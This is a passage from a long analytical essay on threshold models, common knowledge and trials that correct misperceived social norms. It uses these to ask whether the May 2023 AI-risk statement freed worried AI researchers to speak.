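In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Lohmann (1994) studied 42 Monday demonstrations that came in five waves between 1989 and 1991. She argues that the marchers revealed some of the information the public had lacked about how bad the regime was, and that the government could not survive once that information was out. In her view, the marches then slowly died away because the marchers had less left to reveal.

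Safety explains the growth in October 1989 just as well, because joining looked less dangerous after 70,000 people had marched and gone home unharmed. It explains the decline less well, since marching should have been safest after the regime had given way. But by then many marchers had what they wanted, so they had reason to stay home. Leipzig is a good example of disclosures prompting further disclosures, but the turnout figures alone cannot show how much of the growth came from safety and how much from evidence.

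### Can the theory fail?

A theory of thresholds can seem to explain any outcome, because researchers can attribute a riot to thresholds that were close together and the absence of a riot to a gap between them. They can infer each person's threshold from the order in which people acted, but Granovetter admitted that this is a tautology unless the thresholds then predict something else.

He described one attempt to make them do so. David Dozier had data on when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. He used 18 villages to estimate how thresholds depended on women's circumstances, then predicted adoption in the other five. The model did worse than standard methods when the estimates explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and much better when they explained more than half. But this was not a true forecast, because some of the circumstances Dozier used could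 not have been measured before the period he was predicting.

Granovetter also said his model would be useless when few people are influenced by what others do. When a shower starts, for example, people on the street put up their umbrellas at the same time because they are all getting wet, and few of them are copying one another. If most people's thresholds are either zero or so high that they would never act, the number of others who have acted does not help predict what they will do. There is a serious possibility that experts who spoke out in 2023 were likewise reacting to ChatGPT more than to one another.

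In *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, an essay on the Arab Spring uprisings, Slee (2012) aimed much of his criticism at Kuran. He argued that a nation of people hiding their discontent looks the same as a contented nation until it rebels, so observers can diagnose preference falsification only afterwards. He also thought the concept makes it easy to read one's own opinions into other people's silence, and gave as an example Kuran's claim that Americans hide their opposition to affirmative action.

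Slee is right that silence proves nothing, but there can be evidence of hidden opinions before an uprising. For example, *Now out of Never* cites a 1983 article on how East Europeans would vote if they could. Slee's warning still applies to anyone who assumes, without a survey, that silent researchers were worried.

Slee also called the assumption of safety in numbers weak. A government can ignore a small protest but may feel forced to crush a large one, and Tiananmen Square did not become safer as it filled. Some protesters want to provoke the authorities, and others join large protests because large protests matter more. The assumption fits researchers who fear ridicule better than employees, whose managers may tolerate one outspoken critic but not fifty. Slee also complained that cascade models leave out identity, symbols and organisations. The May 2023 statement had an organisation behind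 it and famous names at the top, which the ten-person example reduces to an organiser and three anonymous colleagues.

Kuran ignores each person's influence on the outcome, but this matters less than it may seem. In a small model by Lohmann (1997), people protest only because their action might decide the outcome. Ten people can overthrow a regime if three of them act, and each knows only her own cost of acting. The model has three equilibria. In the first, nobody acts. In the second, each person acts with a probability of about 4 percent, and in the third, about 28 percent. The same people with the same costs can therefore be quiet or active, depending on what they expect of one another.

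A more important simplification is that Granovetter's people know their thresholds exactly and would wait forever for the right number of others to speak. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulates people who make mistakes, so that someone with a threshold of 2 occasionally speaks after only one other person has, or falls silent at random. Macy and Evtushenko expected this to make groups harder to predict, but a little randomness made them more predictable. Cascades depended less on whether one particular person was present, because sooner or later someone spoke before their threshold was reached. Randomness could even start a cascade in a group with too few people willing to go first, and its effects were stronger in larger groups.

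In a large field, a silence that is ready to break may break without a list of signatories, which makes it harder to give an organiser credit. If researchers spoke more freely in the months after a statement, the statement may have caused the change or only brought it forward by a few weeks.

### Signs of a reputational cascade

The theory is easier to test if observers decide in advance what they would expect to see. Four signs together would point to a reputational cascade:

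- Before the event, more people were privately worried than said so in public, according to anonymous answers they gave at the time. When researchers asked 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990 about their part in the protests, Lohmann objected that the respondents already knew the revolution had succeeded, which would colour their answers.
- Public expression then rose much more than private worry did. If the share of researchers who worry in private stays at 40 percent while the share who say so goes from 10 to 30 percent, the extra speakers were probably there all along. If both shares go from 10 to 30 percent, people have changed their minds, perhaps because of an informational cascade or because of something that happened in the world.
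- People who spoke late mentioned those who spoke early. Someone who says "I felt able to say this once Hinton had" is describing a threshold. Someone who says "Hinton convinced me" is describing persuasion, and someone who mentions only ChatGPT may have been responding to the rain.
- The penalties for speaking fell as the number of speakers grew. Colleagues should mock the worried less, and people who speak up should lose fewer grants, jobs and invitations. If the penalties had already fallen before many people spoke, something else had made speaking safer, and the early speakers deserve less of the credit.

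Each sign can appear without a cascade. Public expression can rise faster than worry because journalists have started asking, and late speakers may cite a famous name out of politeness. The second sign is the hardest to fake, but detecting it requires surveys that ask the same question, anonymously, before and after the event. Later sections examine whether all four signs appear among AI researchers and officials.

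## Why it matters that everyone sees the same list

To get all ten colleagues to speak, the organiser who released three names at once needed everyone to see the names and to know that the others had seen them. Someone who will speak only if others do has to predict what her colleagues will do, while they are trying to predict what she will do.

In *Rational Ritual*, a book about how ceremonies help people act together, Chwe (2001) describes two co-workers on a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to them to get off and join her for a drink. Each wants to go only if the other does. One of them hears the shout and sees his colleague look up, but cannot tell whether she has noticed him. He knows about the invitation and knows that she does too, but he stays on the bus because she may think he missed it and stay on herself.

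### Two colleagues and a friend who carries messages

Anna and Ben, who at lunch hid their worry about AI, could each admit to it at the next department meeting. Suppose each gains 2 if both speak, loses 4 by speaking alone, and gets 0 by staying silent.

| | Ben speaks | Ben stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Anna speaks | Anna 2, Ben 2 | Anna −4, Ben 0 |
| Anna stays quiet | Anna 0, Ben −4 | Anna 0, Ben 0 |

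If Anna thinks Ben will speak with probability q, speaking is worth 2q − 4(1 − q) to her, which is positive when q is above two thirds.

Now a friend tells Anna in confidence that Ben is worried, and tells Ben in confidence that Anna is. They have shared knowledge, but Anna doesn't know that the friend spoke to Ben. As far as she can tell, Ben still believes she finds the idea silly, so he would expect to be the only one speaking up and would keep quiet. She therefore keeps quiet too. Ben reasons the same way, and neither speaks at the meeting.

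The friend could go back and tell Anna that Ben knows about her worry. But Ben may still think that Anna doesn't know about his worry, and so expect her to keep quiet. Each further private message would settle one doubt about what Anna or Ben knows about the other's knowledge, but leave another. If the friend says it aloud with both of them in the room, no such doubt remains.

Even with common knowledge, two people may not speak. If each expects the other to keep quiet, each does best to keep quiet too. Common knowledge makes it possible for them to speak together safely, but each still needs some reason to expect the other to speak.

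### The formal definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* explains two well-known definitions of common knowledge, one given by the philosopher David Lewis in 1969 and the other by the game theorist Robert Aumann in 1976.

Aumann's approach begins with a set of possible worlds, meaning complete descriptions of how things might be. Each person can tell some of these worlds apart but not others. A person knows a claim A if it is true in every world that she cannot tell apart from the actual one. Then

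K¹(A) = the worlds in which everyone knows A

K²(A) = the worlds in which everyone knows that K¹(A) holds

and so on. A is common knowledge if the actual world belongs to K¹(A), K²(A), K³(A) and every later set in the series.

Nobody could check an endless series, so Aumann found an equivalent test. It starts from the actual world and moves to any world that somebody cannot tell apart from it, then to any world that somebody, perhaps a different person, cannot tell apart from that one, and so on. A is common knowledge if it is true in every world reached this way.

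After the friend's first two confidences, Anna and Ben both know that they are both worried. But Anna cannot tell the actual world apart from one in which the friend said nothing to Ben. In that second world, Ben cannot rule out a third in which Anna has no worries. So it is not common knowledge that both are worried, because two steps lead to a world where that is false.

Lewis was more interested in how people come to have such knowledge. In his account it grows out of a public event that meets three conditions, which the publication of a list can illustrate:

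- Everyone has reason to believe that the list came out.
- Its coming out gives everyone reason to believe that everyone else has reason to believe it too.
- It gives everyone reason to believe something further, such as that hundreds of experts are worried.

If people also assume that the others reason as they do from the same background, all the layers follow. Lewis required only that people have reason to believe each layer, so nobody has to think through them all. He later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate because what a group believes in this way may be false. The May 2023 list, for example, gave readers reason to believe that Schneier feared extinction, but he did not.

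Aumann used his definition to prove that two people cannot "agree to disagree". If they start from the same probabilities, and their current estimates of an event are common knowledge between them, the estimates must be equal. Hinton and Ng have made their opinions about AI very public and still disagree, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions fails for them. They may have started from different probabilities, or each may think the other has weighed the evidence badly.

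### Four willing people who stay at home

*Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (Chwe, 1999) combines thresholds and knowledge in one model. Each person learns the thresholds only of those she talks to, and acts only if she is certain that enough others will. Everyone decides at the same time. A threshold includes the person herself, so someone with a threshold of three needs two others to act with her. In a group of four, someone with a threshold of five will never act.

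Eva, Farid, Grace and Hugo all have a threshold of three. In the first network they form a square. Eva and Grace each talk to both Farid and Hugo but never to each other, and Farid and Hugo never talk to each other.

Eva knows that Farid and Hugo are willing, which makes three including her. But she can't be sure that Farid will turn up. He talks to Grace, and for all Eva knows, Grace would never act. In that case Farid would know of only one other willing person, Eva, and would stay at home. Hugo also talks to Grace, so Eva can't count on him either, and she stays at home. The other three are in the same position, each unsure about the person in the opposite corner. So nobody acts, even though all four are willing and each knows that at least three are.

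Aumann's test leads to the same conclusion. Eva cannot tell the actual world apart from one in which Grace refuses, and in that world Farid cannot rule out that Hugo refuses as well, which would leave only two willing people.

In the second network, which Chwe calls a kite, Eva, Farid and Grace all talk to one another, while Hugo talks only to Grace. Eva again knows of two willing people, but this time she knows that they talk to each other. She therefore knows that Farid knows about the same three people as she does, so she acts. Farid is in the same position and acts too. Grace can rely on both of them and does not need Hugo. Hugo knows that Grace is willing but knows nothing about Eva or Farid, so he stays at home, although he would have joined if he had known that three people were going.

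Both networks have four links, and Eva and Farid have two contacts in each, but in the kite their contacts know each other. News travels faster through scattered acquaintances than through close friends, whose friends are mostly the same people. Yet Doug McAdam found that having a close tie to another potential volunteer was associated with joining the Freedom Summer civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964, while having a weak tie was not. Chwe's explanation is that friends who know each other's friends can be sure of one another. In his simulations, close ties did better when thresholds were low and scattered ties did better when they were high, since somebody who needs fifteen others is unlikely to find them all among her closest friends.

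A laboratory team that eats lunch together resembles the triangle in the kite. A lecturer who knows one worried person at each of ten universities is more like Eva in the square. A published list could help her more than the team because it lets her contacts see one another.

The silence in the square depends on strict assumptions. If the four people passed on what they knew, Eva would soon hear about Grace from Farid, and all of them could act. But people may hesitate to repeat what a colleague told them in confidence, and the more embarrassing the opinion, the longer the silence should last. Chwe also found that simple threshold models exaggerate how easily a cascade breaks. The ten-person example is so fragile partly because the people who speak early know nothing about those who would follow.

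### The problem of exactness

Few real situations leave no doubt at any layer of knowledge. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein used what he called the electronic mail game to show how much a little doubt can matter. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Lizzi and Joanna want to have dinner where their favourite chef is cooking. He is at branch A of a restaurant with probability 0.51 and at branch B with probability 0.49. If they meet at the right branch, each gains 2, and if they meet at the wrong one, each gets 0. Anyone who arrives alone gets 0 at A but loses 4 at B.

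Only Lizzi learns where the chef is. If he is at B, her computer sends Joanna a message. Joanna's computer automatically confirms it, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost.

1. If the chef is at A, Lizzi sends nothing and goes to A.
2. If Joanna receives nothing, the chef is almost certainly at A, since the chance that he is at B and the message got lost is only 0.49 × 0.01. She goes to A.
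3. If Lizzi sends a message and hears nothing back, either her message got lost (probability 0.01) or the reply did (0.99 × 0.01). The first is slightly more likely, and in that case Joanna is going to A. Going to B would therefore lose Lizzi 4 more than half the time and gain her at most 2 otherwise. She goes to A, although she knows that the chef is not there.
4. If Joanna receives the message, confirms it and hears nothing more, the same sum tells her that Lizzi has probably not received the confirmation and is going to A. So Joanna goes to A as well.

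The same argument applies to any number of messages. After seventeen confirmations, both still go to the wrong restaurant, as if they had never communicated. Rubinstein thought we would expect people to behave differently.

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, repaired the theory by replacing certainty with a probability, p. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, define a claim as **common p-belief** when each person gives it a probability of p or more, each also gives a probability of p or more to the claim that all of them do, and so on without limit.

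Suppose Anna and Ben have the same chance of seeing a published list, and each plans to speak after seeing it. Anna gains 2 if Ben also speaks and loses 4 if he doesn't. If the chance is 70 percent, she expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.2 from speaking, so the plan works. At 60 percent she expects to lose 0.4, so it fails. The list does not have to reach everyone, but Anna has to believe that it reached more than two thirds of the people she is worried about.

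In the e-mail game, the chance of losing any one message is tiny, but a player who gets no reply thinks her own last message probably failed. Monderer and Samet showed that turning off the automatic replies can solve the problem. Lizzi then sends one message, which has a 99 percent chance of arriving, and can go to B with confidence because she isn't expecting an answer. A newspaper is similar in that its readers don't confirm they have received it.

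Some philosophers doubt that people ever have common knowledge in the strict sense. Harvey Lederman argued in 2018 that two people looking at the mast of the same toy boat cannot know exactly how tall it looks to each other, and that these small doubts build up from layer to layer until almost nothing is common knowledge. He thinks people can still coordinate because they do not assume that everyone is perfectly rational. Others dispute his argument. If he is right, the Center for AI Safety could never have created common knowledge in the strict sense, but common p-belief would have been enough for Anna and Ben.

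### Messengers and loudspeakers

Psychologists have tested whether people act on these distinctions. The study by Kyle Thomas and three colleagues, *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014), asked online participants to play butchers and bakers. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger one that depended on the butcher making hot dogs. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes how the participants learned that the price of hot dogs was good:

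- With private knowledge, a messenger told the baker but not the butcher.
- With the first kind of shared knowledge, the messenger told both, but the butcher did not know that the baker knew.
- With the second kind, the butcher also knew that the baker knew, but the layers stopped there.
- With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced the price to everybody.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge*, Thomas said that about 15 percent of people tried to cooperate when they had private knowledge, 50 percent with shared knowledge and 85 percent with common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science puts these figures at about 10 percent, just under half and about 90 percent.

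The loudspeaker made a large difference, but half of the participants took the risk without it, contrary to strict theory. Common p-belief fits this result better, since people may have judged that their partner would probably cooperate. The game also left out much of what makes speaking up hard, because the partners were strangers playing for modest profits and did not have to work together for years afterward.

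A loudspeaker might also prompt people to act without making them think about what others know. Corals release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon without any beliefs about other corals. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) used this comparison in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* to explain why they tested people's beliefs directly.

In the first study, 60 people read short stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. In one story, a car crashes in front of their shared garden. In the public version, they are both there when it happens. In another version, Sally's roommate sees the crash and phones her to say that Edward saw it too, so Sally knows that Edward knows about the crash, but he does not know that she does.

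Participants then rated, out of 100, how certain they were that Edward was thinking various thoughts. When the crash was public, their average rating for the thought that a crash had happened was 88. Thoughts with two, four and six layers of knowledge about knowledge averaged 76, 74 and 73. Ideal reasoners would have rated them all 100, but the ratings fell only a little as layers were added. In the version with the telephone call, participants were much less certain that Edward had the layered thoughts.

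The researchers also showed participants a sentence with 18 layers of knowledge, far too many for anyone to follow, and asked which of three commentators they agreed with. The first thought that Edward and Sally had the knowledge however many layers there were, the second that they did not, and the third that it was impossible to tell. After a public crash, 63 percent chose the first commentator, while 23 percent wrongly did so after the telephone call.

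In the second study, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards who see a student spill coffee in a library. Ninety percent of participants accepted the 18-layer sentence when the guards could see each other, compared with 18 percent when bookshelves hid the guards from each other.

People usually infer deep mutual knowledge from a public event without working through the layers, but they sometimes lose track of the layers and see too little mutual knowledge. De Freitas and colleagues call this recursion collapse. They use the term recursion extrapolation for the opposite error, treating private knowledge as if everyone had it. For example, a researcher may read about a list on a specialist website, assume that her whole department has seen it, and speak up to colleagues who haven't heard of it. The samples were small and the scenes had only two characters, so the percentages may not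 apply to a profession of many thousands.

Chwe found some evidence outside the laboratory in television advertisements for 119 American brands. He identified "social" goods such as beer, which people want more when others buy them. Makers of these goods paid about 20 percent more to reach each thousand households, once he had adjusted for the audience's age, sex and income. They bought time on the most popular programmes, whose viewers know that many others are watching. Beer and other products for men dominated the sample, and Chwe admitted that his result might reflect something about beer drinkers rather than about social goods.

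### A hundred interviews, a survey and a page of names

Suppose a hundred worried AI researchers each gave a separate interview over the course of a year. An interested colleague might read three of them. She would learn those researchers' reasons, which a one-sentence statement leaves out, but she could not assume that her head of department had read the same three. Each researcher would also have taken the risk of speaking alone.

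Worried researchers could instead answer an anonymous survey, which would protect them. Because it would also count people who were not worried, the survey could show what share of the field was worried, which neither the interviews nor a list can do. If every newspaper reported that 40 percent of researchers were worried, that figure could become common knowledge. But nobody would have spoken openly, so a researcher waiting for seven colleagues to go first would still be waiting. The survey might help her in another way, because if she knows that many of her listeners secretly agree with her, and that they know this about one another, she has less reason to expect them to laugh.

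A single dated page of names shows everyone the same people, who have already spoken together in support of the same sentence. News organisations in the United States, Germany and Australia reported the May 2023 statement, so a researcher who mentioned it to a colleague could reasonably expect the colleague to have heard of it. The date gave them a shared event to talk about. Pinker, whose 2025 book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...* covers this research for general readers, told Mounk that something that stands out often solves a coordination problem even when people lack literal common knowledge. Hinton's name probably did this on the May list. However, the list does not show how many people declined to sign, so the survey is much better evidence of how common the worry is.

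Publicity also makes signing harder than confiding in a friend. In another of Pinker's studies, participants sang an Adele song to judges on a video feed. They were much more embarrassed if they believed the judges knew that the singer could see them. People often hint at things to avoid this kind of exposure. A researcher who remarks at lunch that some people are concerned about AI can pretend she was talking about somebody else if her colleagues laugh, but she can't do that once her name is on a list.

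### What weakens publicity

Most people who read about the May 2023 statement had no influence on any AI researcher's career. A worried researcher cares what her colleagues, the people who review her papers and perhaps a funder think. If these groups follow different news, each may discuss the list openly and still be unsure about the others. *Faulty Communication*, an article on variations of the e-mail game, extends Rubinstein's result to groups of more than two people who meet publicly but never all together. Chwe's kite is more encouraging, since three people who knew one another could act without Hugo. A divided profession might therefore have several groups that talk freely among themselves but not with one another.

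People also have to think the statement got enough coverage. De Freitas and colleagues give the example of neighbours who each look through a gap in the curtains and see the same act of vandalism in the courtyard. All of them know about it, but none knows who else was looking. Researchers would be in the same position if each of them got the list in a private e-mail. On a front page it might reach fewer of them, but each would know that the others had probably seen it. Chwe notes that paperback covers advertise millions of copies sold, so buyers know that the book has many other readers. The number of outlets that ran headlines counting the signatories probably did more to show that the news had spread than the counts themselves.

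People can also see the same list and disagree about what it means. Lewis's third condition requires the event to point everyone to the same conclusion. Everyone could see that the heads of three AI companies had signed the May 2023 statement, but some people took this as a sign of real worry and others as marketing, so the worry did not become common knowledge even though the signatures did. Anna might have believed the signatories were sincere and still said nothing because she expected her colleagues to laugh at the list.

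A reader's response depends on how she thinks the others read the list. Chwe gives an example from Nigeria, where in 1976 a proposal for a federal Islamic court of appeal threatened to set off a religious conflict. Yoruba Christians did not feel threatened, because they knew their Muslim neighbours would not treat the proposal as a call to arms.

Public disagreement does not necessarily cancel the effect of a list. After Ng told his readers that he did not share the fear, anyone following the subject could see that well-known researchers disagreed. A worried newcomer would be more comfortable in a field that agreed with her. But if she had believed until then that no serious person shared her worry, she could now take a side in an open argument that her colleagues also knew about.

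## Does revealing what others think change what people say and do?

A list of signatories can free people to speak only if they had underestimated how many others agreed with them, and only if learning the truth changes what they do. Economists and psychologists have tested both conditions in randomised trials, mostly about women's work and climate change. They usually measure how far people misjudge each other's views, then tell a random half of them the true figure.

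### Five hundred husbands in Riyadh

In Saudi Arabia, husbands commonly have the final say over whether their wives work. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a Riyadh hotel in groups of about 30. Each group came from one part of the city, and the average man knew 15 others in his group. The men answered questions anonymously on their phones, and every other chair faced the back of the room so that nobody could read a neighbour's screen. Of the 500, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. On average, they guessed that only 63 percent of the others would agree, even though the best guesser could win a gift card.

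A random half of the men then saw a chart of how their group had answered. Next, each man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that sends job listings to women. Three to five months later, interviewers called the men to ask what their wives had done since, and got usable answers from 381 of them.

| | Saw no chart | Saw the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the job service | 58 of 247 (23.5%) | 81 of 253 (32.0%) |
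| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 11 of 190 (5.8%) | 31 of 191 (16.2%) |
| Wife had been to an interview for one | 2 of 190 (1.1%) | 11 of 191 (5.8%) |
| Wife had a job outside the home | 14 of 190 (7.4%) | 18 of 191 (9.4%) |

The difference in sign-ups is 8.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points, so the true effect could be almost nothing or almost twice as large. If the true effect is 8.5 points, a trial of this size would reach statistical significance only about 57 percent of the time. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) reports the same difference, but it uses data from the same 500 men. The difference in job applications is harder to attribute to chance, though it relies on what husbands reported by telephone. The difference in employment could easily be due to chance.

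Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask the men their opinions again after showing the chart, so some may have changed their minds. But the effect was about the same among men who had already said they supported women working, so most of those who signed up were probably acting on a view they already held, as the theory of hidden opinions predicts. The chart also seemed to matter only to men who had guessed too low, whose sign-up rate rose from 21 to 34 percent. Among those who had guessed too high, the rate went from 31 to 28 percent. One would expect this difference, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

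The men had answered the researchers honestly. In a separate national survey of about 1,500 married men, 82 percent supported women working when asked directly, and a list experiment put the figure at 80 percent. In a further survey, many men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and those men misjudged other people's opinions far more than men who discussed it often.

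Women responded to the same news. A survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either telephoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20 percent more pay. It told a random group of them that 82 percent of young married men supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the malls from 18 to 33 percent, and the share who turned up there from 15 to 26 percent.

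### Where there was little to correct

Later studies suggest that telling people what others think can undo an old custom only if they were wrong about one another's views and nothing else stands in the way. The Saudi result had made it look as if a little information could be enough.

Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang (2023), in *A Family of Norms*, surveyed 477 students at a university in Riyadh, who also underestimated how many people thought women should be allowed to work. However, 86 percent of the men and 77 percent of the women thought that family life suffers when a mother has a full-time job, and the students knew that others felt this way. Correcting their misjudgement about support for women working did not make them less worried about the effects on families, and on one related question they became more worried. People may accept a correction on one point and hold on to another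 belief that justifies the same behaviour. An AI researcher who learns that respected colleagues fear extinction might likewise stop calling the idea silly and start calling it a distraction.

Alkhuzam and colleagues also cite a 2022 review by Bursztyn and David Yang, which found that the effects of such corrections shrank over time. The effect on Saudi job applications, which interviewers counted months afterwards, is therefore unusual.

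For *Intricate Dawn or Window for Rapid, Transformative Change?* (2026), Iversen, Barooah and colleagues asked a man and a woman from each of 903 households in 50 villages in rural Bangladesh what they thought about women working and what they expected others in their village to think. Most approved of women helping to make decisions about farming and running a business from home, but far fewer approved of women working outside the home. Their guesses about their neighbours were only slightly wrong on average. The most common mistake was **false consensus**, overestimating how many people share one's own opinion. Iversen and colleagues concluded that cheap ways of correcting these guesses would not work there, although they did not test any. An honest public list of everyone in favour of women working outside the home might have shown supporters that they had fewer allies than they thought.

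A much larger trial in India may show whose opinions influence people. J-PAL's *The Impact of Correcting Men's Misperceptions of Beliefs about Gender* describes an experiment with about 25,000 couples, in which some men learn what men of their own caste think about women working and others learn what upper-caste men think. J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomised trials, lists the results as forthcoming. A strong response to upper-caste men's views would suggest that people are influenced by those of higher status as well as by their equals, which matters for a statement headed by two Turing Award winners.

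### Telling people that others know

The men in Riyadh each saw a chart on their own phone and could not tell who else had seen it. Some of them acted anyway, as did about half the players in the butcher-and-baker game who had no loudspeaker. In *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior*, Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to know that others have heard the same news.

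Researchers visited 5,201 women in 150 villages in Kyrgyzstan. Some women heard that, in one expert's opinion, 7 in 10 people in the country wanted women to be more politically active. Others heard an expert's estimate of 1 in 10. Within each group, the researchers told a random set of women that other members of the community were getting the same information. They then recorded who went to an important community meeting.

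Women who heard the higher estimate put support about 5 points higher than the other women did, but they were no more likely to attend. When women knew that others had heard the estimate too, the gap in attendance between the two groups widened by 3 points. The evidence for this is weak, since chance alone would produce a change that large about one time in ten. Nearly all of the change came from women who had heard the lower estimate, who were 3.6 points less likely to attend if they thought their neighbours had heard it too. Women who had heard the higher estimate were not noticeably more likely to attend when they thought their neighbours had too.

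The researchers also asked 3,760 women in the same villages to imagine a woman attending a political meeting. Those asked to imagine that they opposed this were more willing to punish her if they also imagined that the village opposed it. Apparently, people who disapprove are more willing to act when they think others agree with them, too. A list of respected names might therefore protect a worried researcher by making her critics hesitate, even if it does not make her braver.

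### Climate change

Climate change is a harder test, because people badly underestimate each other's support for action but also have other reasons for doing little. In a worldwide survey described in Anthropocene Magazine's *You're probably underestimating the willingness of your fellow citizens to act* (2024), 69 percent of people said they would give 1 percent of their income to fight climate change, but on average they thought 43 percent of their compatriots would. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, put the average gap between actual and perceived willingness at 28.7 percentage points when each of the 125 countries counts equally. In the United States, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, surveyed 6,119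 people and found that they underestimated support for climate policies by nearly half.

Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, tried to correct such errors among 3,653 participants in 11 countries. They used real polling figures for each country because many earlier trials had used invented ones, which may have exaggerated the effects. In every country, people underestimated how many of their compatriots accepted that humans are changing the climate, with the gap ranging from 7.5 points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. The researchers then tested whether learning the true figure made participants who accepted human-caused climate change more willing to change their own lifestyle, support government action or voice their opinion.

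The information had almost no effect on anything except willingness to speak, where the effect was only 0.05 standard deviations. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small. The 90 percent interval ran from −0.02 to 0.11, so the true effect may be zero.

Galdikiene, Jaraite and Kajackaite (2026), in *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies*, compared what people do in private with what they do in front of others. They asked 1,587 American Democrats and Republicans to guess how many voters supported a carbon tax whose proceeds would cut other taxes, and showed some of them the true figure. Each participant then divided $10 between themselves and an organisation that lobbies for climate policies, and named the smallest payment they would accept to join a video call about climate policy with someone from their own party.

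People who had underestimated support did not give more after seeing the true figure, and people who had overestimated it gave less. But those who saw the figure accepted a smaller payment for joining the discussion. In an earlier trial by Peter Andre and colleagues, which the article also describes, a similar correction made people more willing to spend money on fighting climate change but not more willing to take part in political activism. The results are inconsistent, even on the same subject.

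Kuran's formula helps to explain why the donations hardly moved. Nobody else sees a private donation, so the reputational payoff R plays no part in it, and learning that one's neighbours approve removes no penalty. Reputation does matter in a conversation, where other people hear what is said. In Riyadh the sign-up was private, but neighbours would eventually have seen a wife going out to work, so other men's opinions probably weighed on the decision. On this reading, correcting people's beliefs about what others think works best when others' disapproval was the main obstacle and the behaviour is visible. Voicing a fear of extinction meets both conditions if Krueger was right that researchers were afraid of mockery.

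### Why more company can mean fewer volunteers

In an experiment in Hong Kong, Davide Cantoni and colleagues asked people whether they planned to join a protest for democracy and how many others they expected to go. Shortly before the protest, the researchers told some participants how many others actually planned to go. According to Shadmehr, in *Protest Puzzles*, people who learned that others were more likely to protest became less likely to go themselves. This contradicts the assumption made so far that people become more willing to act as others join in.

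The usual explanation is **free riding**, which means leaving others to provide something that benefits everyone. A protester who wants a big crowd and learns that there will be one can stay at home and still get what she wants.

Shadmehr shows that free riding and safety in numbers can both follow from the probability that one person's participation will decide the result. Suppose a researcher has ten colleagues, and the university will hold a debate on AI risk if at least three of the eleven ask for one. Her request decides the matter only if exactly two of her colleagues ask.

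- If each colleague has a 20 percent chance of asking, the chance that hers is the deciding request is 30 percent.
- If each has a 50 percent chance, it falls to 4 percent, because there will probably be enough requests without her.

Now suppose the university requires nine requests. When each colleague's chance of asking rises from 20 to 50 percent, the chance that her request is decisive rises from less than 0.01 percent to 4 percent. Learning that her colleagues are more willing to ask therefore gives her a reason to leave it to them when the goal is easy, but a reason to join them when it is hard. Shadmehr applies the same reasoning to the Hong Kong march, which had modest aims, and to the Iranian revolution, where the crowd had to bring down a government.

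Getting newspapers to discuss extinction from AI was closer to the easy goal, since a few famous scientists could manage it. A lecturer who only wanted the subject in the news could reasonably think that Hinton had taken care of it, so a list meant to encourage her might have convinced her that she didn't need to sign. She can't free ride if she wants to stop pretending in front of her colleagues, because nobody else can do that for her. She also has little reason to free ride when signing takes only a few minutes, as it does once the fear of mockery has gone.

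People who care about others are less tempted to free ride. In Shadmehr's model of a society of N people, the chance that one person decides the outcome is about 1 in N, but the number who benefit grows with N. Someone who values each stranger's gain at one hundredth of her own would therefore accept a personal loss of about 1 percent of what success is worth to her, even in a society of millions. The same reasoning applies to a researcher who truly expects extinction, because she has more than her own interests in mind.

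Esenaliev and colleagues note that some studies of protest have found free riding and others have found that people join because others do, so the Hong Kong result does not refute threshold models. It does show that a researcher can do the opposite of what those models predict, speaking when few others do and stopping when many have.

### A committed quarter

In an experiment published in *Science* in 2018, Damon Centola and three colleagues tested how many people it takes to change a group's habits. They recruited 194 people and formed ten online groups of 20 to 30 members. In each round, two members saw a picture of the same face and earned money if they typed the same name for it. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates of the researchers began insisting on a different one. The confederates generally won the others over if they made up at least about a quarter of the group, and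 failed if there were fewer of them.

The experiment does not show that a quarter of a profession can change what everyone else says. The players had no opinions about the names, and they lost money only by failing to match their partner. A scientist who thinks that extinction from AI is nonsense has a reason to resist, whatever share of her colleagues disagree. The researchers' model also predicts that the tipping point depends on how many past rounds the players remember.

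A 2021 experiment by James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler came closer to the problem of silence. Players gradually came to prefer a new way of behaving, but those who switched early paid a penalty for being different. Many groups kept the old behaviour even after it had become bad for them, partly because players had set the penalties too high. Helping players reach a common understanding of the benefits of change led most groups to switch. The tipping point therefore depends on the penalty for standing out, and the 25 percent figure comes from a game in which that penalty was small and opinions played no part.

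The confederates also repeated the name they were promoting in every round, whereas someone who signs a statement may never mention it again. If a quarter of a department's staff signed but none of them brings up the subject with colleagues, the department has no committed minority in Centola's sense.

### From a percentage to a list of names

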